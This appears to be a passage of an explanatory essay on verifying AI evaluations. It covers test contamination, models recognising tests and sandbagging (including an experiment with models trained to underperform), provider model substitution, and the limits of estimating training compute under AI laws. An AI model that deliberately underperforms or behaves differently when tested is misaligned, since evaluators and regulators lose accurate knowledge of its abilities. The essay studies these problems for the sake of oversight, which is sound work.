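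A fresh evaluation also has to be large. To detect the invented 5-point excess above, a tester might write 200 new tasks, on which the model would score about 75 per cent. The difference between the old and new scores would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a gap of 5 could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to half of the gap would take more than 600 new tasks.

Fresh tasks are written after the developer collected its training data. They stop being fresh when the next model comes out, if anyone has published them in the meantime. Secret tasks last longer, but the developer of a sealed model receives every question and could keep a copy and train on it, even by accident. The tester would have to rely on the developer's promise not to. The tester keeps the answers, but skilled people or another model could often work them out. Careful testers should therefore treat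 a secret task as partly used up once they have given it to a sealed model. Tasks are also harder to replace than the pennies assayers melted, because the mint made millions of pennies to the same standard, while each new set of tasks differs in difficulty from the last.

### Models that can tell a test from ordinary use

A coin's metal could not respond to being tested, but a model's output depends on the text it receives, and test questions often look different from ordinary ones. They may be unusually tidy, come with a list of options, or describe an office where every email bears on one moral choice. If a model can detect these signs, it may behave differently in a test.

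In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and records of model behaviour from 61 datasets, covering both tests and real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. They scored the answers by how often a randomly chosen test was rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen example of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both did better on records of models working with tools than on ordinary chats.

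These models were answering a direct question, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which reports the company's tests of that model, gives a figure of about 13 per cent for the share of conversations with an automated tester in which the model wrote, unprompted, that it might be in a test. The true rate of recognition could be higher, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The rate could also be higher or lower with different tests. Both figures come from 2025 models, and there is little reason to think that later models are worse at recognising tests.

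A model that recognises a test can still get an accurate score. It might work just as well as usual, or more carefully, as students often do in an exam. The danger for claims about ability is sandbagging, in which a model scores below its real ability. A developer could want a low score if a high one would bring legal duties or delay a release, and training might lead a model to underperform without anyone intending it. The mint master, by contrast, had a reason to cheat in only one direction, by making coins look better than they were.

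The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an experiment with outside partners to see whether testers could catch this. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to score below their true ability on certain evaluations (Taylor et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A second team tried to identify those models by studying the models' answers, examining their internal numbers, and giving them extra training, but it could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. The methods based on answers alone failed, while those that looked inside the models were more promising but sometimes raised false alarms.

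Extra training worked best at recovering the hidden ability. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task consistently restored the sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, because ordinary elicitation had not brought out everything they could do. A higher score after training therefore shows that the first score was too low, but not whether that was deliberate. This may not matter much to someone who only wants to know what the model can do. But the method requires the tester to change the model's parameters, and most outsiders can't do that to a sealed model without the developer's help.

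The experiment is limited because the institute's colleagues made the sandbagging models on purpose. A model that came to underperform in some other way might be easier or harder to find. The second team also knew that some of the five models were probably sandbagging. An ordinary tester wouldn't have that warning, and may have only one model to examine.

### Answers that anyone can check

People can check some answers without knowing where they came from. If a model gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can multiply them to check. The result doesn't depend on whether the developer is honest, which prompt it used, or whether the model recognised a test. As with a fire assay, the person checking needs only the object and their own equipment.

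A mathematical proof can have this property if it is written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Lean's core is a fairly small program that accepts a line only if it follows from axioms, definitions, or lines already accepted. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof's 17 million lines of Lean were too many for anyone to read, but checking it didn't require that. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude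 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed a later version of only 76,000 lines.

People still have to trust Lean's core program, though it has already checked thousands of other proofs and other programs can repeat its work. They also have to read the final statement and check that it matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, since a computer would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The statement is a few lines and some standard definitions, far less reading than the proof. In physics the statement may need more expert judgement. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while the company had not released the 1,147-page written version.

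A proof of an open problem also avoids two of the difficulties with ordinary evaluations. The model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found, and it can't get a false proof past Lean by behaving differently in a test. But Lean verifies only the theorem, which isn't enough to establish the model's ability. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The proof therefore shows what a mathematician at Anthropic and an Anthropic model could do together, but not how far the model would have got alone or with a less able mathematician.

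One success also doesn't show how often a model succeeds. If a developer gave its model 1,000 open problems and the model solved three, the developer could publish three correct proofs, and outsiders who checked them would learn nothing about the other 997 problems unless the developer disclosed them. To find out what Claude can do in mathematics without help, a tester would have to choose the problems beforehand, leave the model to work alone, and publish the failures as well as the proofs.

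## Checking that the model being served is the model that was tested

An evaluation score is useful to customers only if they get the model that was tested. In one respect this is easier to check with models than with coins, because copies of a parameter file can be identical, and an evaluation of one applies to every identical copy. Pennies from the same mint varied, so the jury at the Trial of the Pyx tested a sample and drew conclusions about the rest.

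A hash shows whether two copies of a file are identical. SHA-256, a widely used method, reads the file in small blocks and mixes each block into a running number 256 binary digits long. The final number is the hash, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit anywhere in the file changes about half the binary digits of the hash, and nobody has published a way to make two files with the same hash. A verifier needs the file being served, to compute its hash, and a trusted copy of the hash of the file that the evaluators tested. The evaluators can publish that hash without revealing the model's parameters.

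Someone who uses a model over the internet doesn't have the model file. The company that runs the model (the provider), which may or may not be its developer, could publish the right hash while running something else. The customer sends the name of a model and receives text. As *One Token Is Enough* (2026) puts it, "Nothing in this exchange proves that the advertised model produced the answer".

### How the served model can differ

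A provider might serve a different model from the one tested to save money. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only 35 if the provider rounds each parameter to 4 bits. The compressed model needs fewer chips, and customers may not notice the difference. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compressed Meta's Llama 3 70B to 8 bits per parameter, and its score on a broad multiple-choice test fell only from 78.2 to 77.8 per cent.

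A provider can also update the parameters without changing the name, add instructions to every question, change the rule for picking tokens, or send some requests to another model. These changes can be accidental. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its software from picking the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises people who run the Kimi K2 model to update its chat template, which puts a conversation into the format the model expects, because older versions caused errors when the model used tools. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes substitution from cases where the provider believes it is serving the same model throughout, but either can make an old evaluation score misleading.

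Some providers disclose that they switch models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards blocked certain requests about biology and cybersecurity, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer them instead. Anthropic's customer guide says that the safeguards were deliberately cautious and sometimes caught harmless technical work. Anthropic later used Opus 5 as the substitute for biology. Switching affects evaluations of the service. Suppose Fable would answer 90 per cent of a set of biology questions correctly and the weaker model 70 per cent. If the safeguards redirect 60 per cent of the questions at random, the score will be 78 per cent, which is accurate for the service but not for either model.

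Users could see these switches, but Fortune (2026) reported that another safeguard weakened some answers without telling the user, and that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. According to WinBuzzer (2026), the safeguard targeted suspected distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. WinBuzzer also reports that, after complaints, Anthropic apologised and began sending such requests visibly to Opus 4.8. Outsiders would have struggled to find the hidden safeguard by sampling, because at 0.03 per cent a tester would need about 10,000 ordinary requests for a 95 per cent chance of including even one affected answer, and would then have to recognise it.

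### Comparing samples of answers

The cheapest tests ask a service the same question many times and compare its answers with those of a reference copy that the tester has reason to believe is genuine. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use questions that offer a short list of choices, such as colours or numbers. Models told to choose at random still pick some options more often than others, and the options they pick most often differ from model to model.

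Suppose the reference copy answered "blue" 600 times in 1,000, "green" 300 times and "red" 100 times. The tester then puts the same question to the suspect service 50 times.

| Answer | Expected | Observed | Squared difference divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 30 | 20 | 3.33 |
| Green | 15 | 20 | 1.67 |
| Red | 5 | 10 | 5.00 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 10.00 |

Statisticians call the total in the last column chi-squared. With three possible answers, the probability that an honest service reaches a total of *x* or more by chance is about e^(−*x*/2), which is 0.7 per cent for a total of 10. This calculation treats the reference frequencies as exact. Miao and colleagues also allow for chance variation in the 1,000 reference answers, which here lowers the total to 9.3 and raises the probability to 0.9 per cent. A tester who tolerates false alarms in 5 per cent of tests would flag the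 service.

Miao and colleagues ask five such questions 50 times each and combine the results. They tried this on 16 models, substituting each one for each of the others. For the four models whose costs they studied, the test was correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Collecting the reference answers cost at most 96 cents per model, and the tester can reuse them.

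The test is much weaker when the provider substitutes another model for only some requests. In the example, the suspect service chose blue, green and red in the proportions 40, 40 and 20. If the provider used that substitute for a fifth of requests, the proportions would be 56, 32 and 12. Fifty answers in those proportions would give a chi-squared of 0.4, which an honest service would exceed about 82 per cent of the time. The differences from the expected proportions are a fifth as large, and chi-squared depends on their squares, so the tester needs 25 times as many answers to get equally strong evidence. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to avoid needing so many by looking for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to give. Partial substitution tends to produce a few such answers, while honest changes in settings tend to shift a whole batch.

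Legitimate changes can also cause false alarms. When Miao and colleagues made small changes to the settings of a genuine Claude model, such as adding a neutral instruction, the test wrongly flagged it in up to 31 per cent of audits. Some of the other models were wrongly flagged even more often.

Longer answers can reveal smaller differences. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) had models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia about ten times each, and counted how often two continuations had the same token in the same position. If answers from the service match each other much more often than they match the reference answers, the two sets probably come from different models. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test typically caught changes such as compression 77 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models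 in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Chance alone would explain fewer than one of the flags, but the test couldn't distinguish cheating from a mistake in the software.

Cai and colleagues had less success with the same method. It detected compression of the smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time. On a larger model, it did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version. They also trained software to recognise compressed models by their writing, but it was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

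### Suspicious resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three resellers with a method that compares a service's answers to those of many known models and names the closest. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model the reseller advertised. The model two of the resellers sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model with public parameters.

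Zhang and colleagues measured their method's error rates on services they set up with known models. It wrongly flagged honest services 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of the substitutions. The method of Gao and colleagues missed about 19 per cent. Even a 3 per cent false-positive rate matters if few providers cheat. If 50 of 1,000 services substitute models, Zhang and colleagues' method would flag about 48 of them along with 28 or 29 honest services, so more than a third of those flagged would be honest.

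Two of the 11 mismatches are weaker evidence of substitution than the rest. The closest match for a service advertised as GPT-4o-mini was GPT-4o, and the closest match for one advertised as GPT-5-mini was GPT-5. A reseller would lose money by serving the larger, more expensive model, so the test may have confused two related models. But at a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. The other nine mismatches far exceed that, so at least some of the resellers were very probably substituting models.

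A service can also pass an identity test and still perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash most closely matched the genuine model, but they answered about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not determine why. The resellers may have changed a setting that matters for difficult questions but hardly affects answers to simple ones.

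Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, publishes the models' parameters and gives customers a way to test performance directly. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks. One tests whether a provider applies the required settings. Another uses competition mathematics, because damage from compression can show up in long answers when it does not in short ones. Moonshot's own service scores 98.4 on the mathematics. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, or 240 chip-hours. An earlier version, which EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* implements, sends a fixed set of prompts and compares the provider's use of tools with Moonshot's. Karvonen and colleagues report that some providers reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity.

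These checks are good at finding mistakes, but a dishonest provider could get around them by recognising their public questions and sending only those to the genuine model. This works against any test with recognisable questions, including requests to choose a colour 50 times in a row. Testers can make their tests harder to recognise by writing new questions that resemble ordinary use and spreading them over many accounts.

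### Reading the probabilities

Some providers report the probability that the model gave to each token along with the text, which tells a tester much more than a sample does. Suppose an update lowers the probability of "blue" from 60 to 58 per cent. A tester who could only count answers would need about 2,400 of them before a 2-point change equalled two standard errors. With access to the probability, the tester could detect the change after a few requests.

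Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, watch for unannounced updates by repeatedly requesting a single token and comparing the average logarithms of the reported probabilities over time. They use averages because the figures vary a little even when the model hasn't changed. The method detected a single step of further training and cost about a thousandth as much as earlier tests. It compares the service with itself on an earlier date, so it needs no copy of the model's parameters, but it can't show that the service was providing the genuine model on that date.

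A tester with a genuine copy of the model can use that copy's probabilities even if the provider reveals none. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes an answer from the service and uses the local copy to find where that answer ranks among many others the model might have given. If the service is running the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly. The method requires public parameters and has not been tested against a provider that knows how it works.

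The provider decides whether to report probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI reported them for the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic reported none. A dishonest provider could stop reporting them, or report genuine ones only when it suspected it was being tested.

### Recomputing answers

Anyone with the parameters can run the model again and see whether it gives the same answer, but even an honest provider's answer may not match exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the chips and on how busy they are. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that always picked the most likely token gave 80 different answers when it received the same prompt 1,000 times.

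Their method tolerates these small differences. A computer's "random" choices of token follow from a starting number called the seed. If the provider uses a known seed, the verifier can run the prompt and answer through a genuine copy of the model and work out which token should have come next at each position. In their tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. The method scores each mismatch by how close the provider's token came to being chosen, because rounding should change only close decisions. After 300 tokens, it could distinguish models compressed to 4 digits from genuine ones almost perfectly, though subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. Checking an answer is also cheaper than generating it, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once.

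The verifier can choose which answers to recheck after the provider has sent them, so recognising test questions no longer helps a provider cheat. If a provider cheats on 1 per cent of its answers, a random recheck of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the dishonest ones. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that used strangers' computers to generate answers for training a model, rechecked some of them at random, paid for valid work and penalised the rest.

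INTELLECT-2 used a method from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). The provider keeps a compact record of the largest numbers inside the model as it runs, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the verifier recomputes them. Ong and colleagues found no errors in their own tests, but Karvonen and colleagues say the method's fixed threshold misses small changes such as compression. A valid record also doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because a provider could write the text itself and then run it through the genuine model. This wouldn't save the provider any computing, but it would let the provider tamper with the answers.

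All these methods require the verifier to have the model's parameters, so most outsiders can't use them if the model is sealed. The developer could still use these methods to check companies that run the model on its behalf.

### Proofs and secure hardware

Cryptographic proofs let someone check a model's calculation without having its parameters. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the parameters much as a hash does. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that those parameters produced it.

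Checking a computation can take much less work than doing it. Multiplying two tables of 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns in the ordinary way takes 10¹² multiplications. A verifier can check a claimed product by multiplying it by a random column of 10,000 numbers, multiplying the same column by the second table and then the first, and comparing the results. This takes about 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, and if the product is wrong, the results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use related methods, with cryptography that lets the verifier avoid handling the tables. Unless someone breaks the cryptography, a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

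Making a proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed a 2024 system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. One proof can cover many tokens. The figures in *Sable* (2026) put zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, or about 13 minutes for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. Ong and colleagues estimated that the same answer would take weeks, because they multiplied the time for one proof by the number of tokens.

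Sable needs 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, partly because it ran on a faster chip. At that rate, proving 2,000 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model would take roughly 30 to 50 seconds. Unlike zkLLM, Sable doesn't yet guarantee that its proofs keep the parameters secret, which the developer of a sealed model would require. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial services that hides the parameters and has the developer commit to them before any proof begins.

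Checking only part of the calculation takes less computation. The method in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves that randomly chosen layers, the successive stages of the calculation, were computed correctly, and it has run on a model with 70 billion parameters. Compression usually alters every layer, so checking any one of them would reveal it. But if a provider altered only one of 80 layers and the verifier checked eight, the change would go undetected 90 per cent of the time. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the numbers passing between blocks of layers, and the customer picks blocks for secure hardware to recompute.

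Secure hardware can also run the whole model. Some recent chips have a protected area whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. The system hashes the software and the parameter file as it loads them, and the chip signs the result with a key that its manufacturer controls. The customer then compares the signed hash with the one the evaluators published. Cai and colleagues found that this protection reduced total output by less than 3 per cent when the server handled 64 requests at once, but by 15 per cent with a single request. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found losses of 4 to 8 per cent on the same type of chip. On newer chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured losses of 1 to 3 per cent with careful configuration and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. They work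 for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in low figures.

With secure hardware, the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and anyone who extracted a signing key could sign a false hash. Outsiders also need to inspect the software the chip has hashed, since that software could load the right parameters and still send some requests elsewhere. Proofs have a similar gap if they cover the parameters but not the instructions the provider adds to each question.

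### Whose copy is the reference

Most of these tests resemble weighing a coin for clipping, because the tester compares something in circulation with a standard to see whether it has changed since it left the maker. Neither comparison shows why something changed. A light coin might be worn instead of clipped, and a model's answers might differ because of a harmless update. The standard also has to be trustworthy, so it shouldn't come from the party being checked, just as a shopkeeper's weights didn't come from the customer offering the coin.

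The resemblance to coin assaying is closest when the developer has published the model's parameters. An outsider can then keep a copy, confirm its hash, and compare any provider's service with it. If the parameters are unpublished, someone who suspects a reseller has to use the developer's own service as the reference, so the test can catch a dishonest reseller only if the developer is honest. If the developer is the suspect, comparing its service with itself on the same day can't show whether it is serving the model that was tested.

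When evaluators test a model, they could collect several thousand answers to short, ordinary questions and keep the questions secret. They could later ask the public service the same questions through customers' accounts. A clear difference in the answers would show that the evaluators' results might no longer apply, or that the developer had given them a different model from the start. Even if the answers matched, the developer could have changed how the model handles subjects the questions did not cover, as Anthropic did with its hidden safeguard.

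## Why a finished model does not show how much compute trained it

Even a customer who knows that the served model is the tested one can't tell how much computation trained it. An assayer can measure the silver in a coin because the silver is still there. Training compute is the number of operations the developer's computers carried out in the past to adjust the model's parameters, and the resulting file doesn't record that number.

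### Parameters times tokens

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token applies to a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research group fills gaps in its database of models, gives it as a formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token counts again each time the developer repeats the data. The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate corrections to the parameters. For each parameter, it calculates how changing the parameter would affect the error and how changing the incoming number would affect it. The computer uses the second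 result to calculate the corrections for the previous layer. Each of these two calculations takes a multiplication and an addition, which adds four operations.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the same design on 30 trillion tokens takes 1.26 × 10²⁵. Both files hold 70 billion numbers, so they are the same size. But the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, so it regulates the second model more strictly. The second model would probably do a little better on tests, but better training text might also have raised the first model's scores.

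The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe real models whose size is a poor guide to their training compute. One developer trained a model with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another model had 3.8 billion parameters but took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, because its developer used 3.3 trillion tokens. The Commission treats 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and only the smaller model met this threshold. A third developer ran the same 61 billion tokens through its model 164 times. Someone who had the exact data set but assumed a single pass would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

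The formula also needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them on each token, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The right figure is 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who assumed that every parameter was used on each token would get 5.4 × 10²⁵, which is 15 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

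### Estimates from speed and price

With a sealed model, outsiders have to guess the number of parameters as well as the number of training tokens. The service's speed gives some indication of size, because the chips must read every active parameter from memory to produce each output token. Suppose a tester receives 140 tokens a second and believes the provider's servers can read 20 terabytes a second. The chips then have time to read about 143 gigabytes per token. That fits a model with about 70 billion active parameters at 16 bits each, or one with about 285 billion at 4 bits. The tester may also be wrong about the servers. Even an exact parameter count would leave the number of training tokens unknown.

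Prices are a worse guide to training compute. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competition drives the price down, so some of the fall may be unrelated to computation.

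The compute needed to use a model can fall while the compute needed to train it stays the same. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 150 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, as much as a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The smaller model would need only a tenth as many operations for each token of an answer.

### Estimates from hardware, power and test scores

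Outsiders who know which chips a developer used and for how long can estimate the training compute. They multiply the number of chips by the time in seconds, the chip's peak speed, and its utilisation, which is the share of peak speed it actually reached. Epoch applies this method to ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020. OpenAI wrote that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At 125 trillion FLOP per second and 30 per cent utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch had to assume the utilisation, which is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large training runs, and the number format, which affects the peak speed.

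Two of the European Commission's examples depend heavily on such an assumption. For an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, the Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation and gets about 10²³ FLOP. Below 46 per cent, the model would fall under the 10²³ threshold. For a language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 chip-hours, the same assumption gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the other formula, that would mean training on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other language model on the list. Probably the chips ran well below 50 per cent utilisation, or some of those hours went on something other than updating this model's parameters.

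Epoch estimates a training run's power use from its chips, and an outsider could reverse the calculation to estimate how many chips a site has. An H100, a common AI chip, draws 700 watts. The rest of the server adds 82 per cent, and the building adds about 8 per cent on top of that, bringing the total to nearly 1.4 kilowatts. A site drawing 27.5 megawatts could therefore be running 20,000 of these chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. But if the operator used them to answer customers' questions for two thirds of that time, training would account for less than 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the site might still draw about the same power.

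Company-wide spending figures don't show how much compute trained any one model either. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch sometimes estimates training compute from test scores. It takes models whose training compute is known, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each test, and reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's scores. For leading models of 2024, it used only comparison models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more so, since less efficient ones would have made the estimates too high. Epoch also warns against using these estimates to study how ability depends on compute, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

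Epoch sorts its estimates of training compute into three grades, each with a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within 10, and "speculative" within 31. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. A speculative estimate of 10²⁵ operations would have a roughly thousandfold range, from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶.

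Most of the figures in the confident grade come from developers' own reports of compute, or of the hardware and data, so the narrowest range applies only if one trusts the developer. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that were possibly above it. For more than a third of these models, a specialist research group couldn't tell whether they exceeded the threshold.

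### How ability can grow without more training compute

An outsider can't work back from a model's scores to the compute that trained it, because a higher score may come from a better algorithm rather than a longer training run. One study summarised in Epoch AI's *All articles* found that between 2014 and 2024, better algorithms improved language models as much as doubling the compute every 5 to 14 months would have. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of between 3.3 and 28 over two years.

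Better data has a similar effect. A developer can remove duplicates and nonsense from the training text so that the model learns more from each token. The formula counts six operations per parameter for every token, whatever its quality.

Developers can also use distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Suppose a teacher model with 200 billion parameters took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and it generates 5 trillion tokens to train a student with 20 billion parameters. Generating text takes two operations per parameter per token, so the tokens take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to produce. Training the student on them takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The student may be far better than a model of its size trained from scratch, because it benefits from the compute used to train the teacher. Testing the student can't settle whether its total should include that compute, which is a legal question.

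In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Much of the computing produces attempts that the developer discards. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the developer trains it on the best ten. Writing the answers takes 200,000 operations per parameter, and training on the best ten takes 60,000. Applying the usual formula to only the tokens used in training would miss 77 per cent of the computing.

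Developers used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Some of that gain comes from computing done when the model is used, which the training total does not include. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored higher on programming tasks when it used more computing at this stage to write several solutions to each task.

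Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best public models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the most advanced models of any size. A tester who inferred size and training compute from ability would overestimate both for these small models.

### The laws that count operations

Lawmakers based thresholds on compute partly because developers can estimate it before a model exists, when nobody can test the model's abilities. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The table shows the main thresholds as of December 2026.

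| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP for presumed systemic risk; 10²³ as a sign of a general-purpose model | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Other tests | The Commission can designate a model on other grounds | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | A revenue test for large developers |
| In force | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |
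| Who makes the count | The developer | The developer | The developer |

The European counting rules are the most detailed. As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. This includes fine-tuning and using another model to write private training text, even drafts that the developer discards. Developers may leave out compute used for evaluations, exploratory research, and generating publicly available text. They may also leave out the compute that trained the teacher in distillation, so the student in the example above would have an official total of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though its teacher took nine times as much to train.

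A developer has to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts. If it expects to pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations, it must notify the Commission within two weeks and state the figure to two significant digits. Otherwise, it must keep tracking the total but doesn't have to notify the Commission. The developer may use any method that is, in its "best judgement", accurate to within 30 per cent, so an honest estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ could belong to a model that took 1.04 × 10²⁵. By comparison, the gold coins that used up almost all of the mint's remedy, or permitted error, in Newton's day were about 0.6 per cent short.

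The two methods the Commission describes can also give different totals for the same run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If they repeat the whole prediction step, the chips do eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The Commission lets developers leave out the repeated work, but a count based on chip use will include it unless someone subtracts it, so that count could be a third higher.

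California's law is much shorter on this point. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". It gives no formula or margin of error for this definition, and the definition doesn't mention text written by other models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the duties apply only to companies that also meet the revenue test. Outsiders can check revenue far more easily than compute, because accountants already audit it.

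According to JD Supra, the version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing. It also covered models distilled from those if the computing cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition, which has no clause on distillation. The amendment also replaced a compute-based test for large developers with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) says large developers under the new test must register by 1 January 2027.

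All three laws thus start from the developer's own count. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find it fairly easy to assess whether the rules cover their models, which may be true for a company with its own records. The Commission has been able to evaluate models and fine developers since August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but even a thorough evaluation of a finished model won't reveal how many tokens it was trained on. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying computing workloads among the field's unsolved problems.

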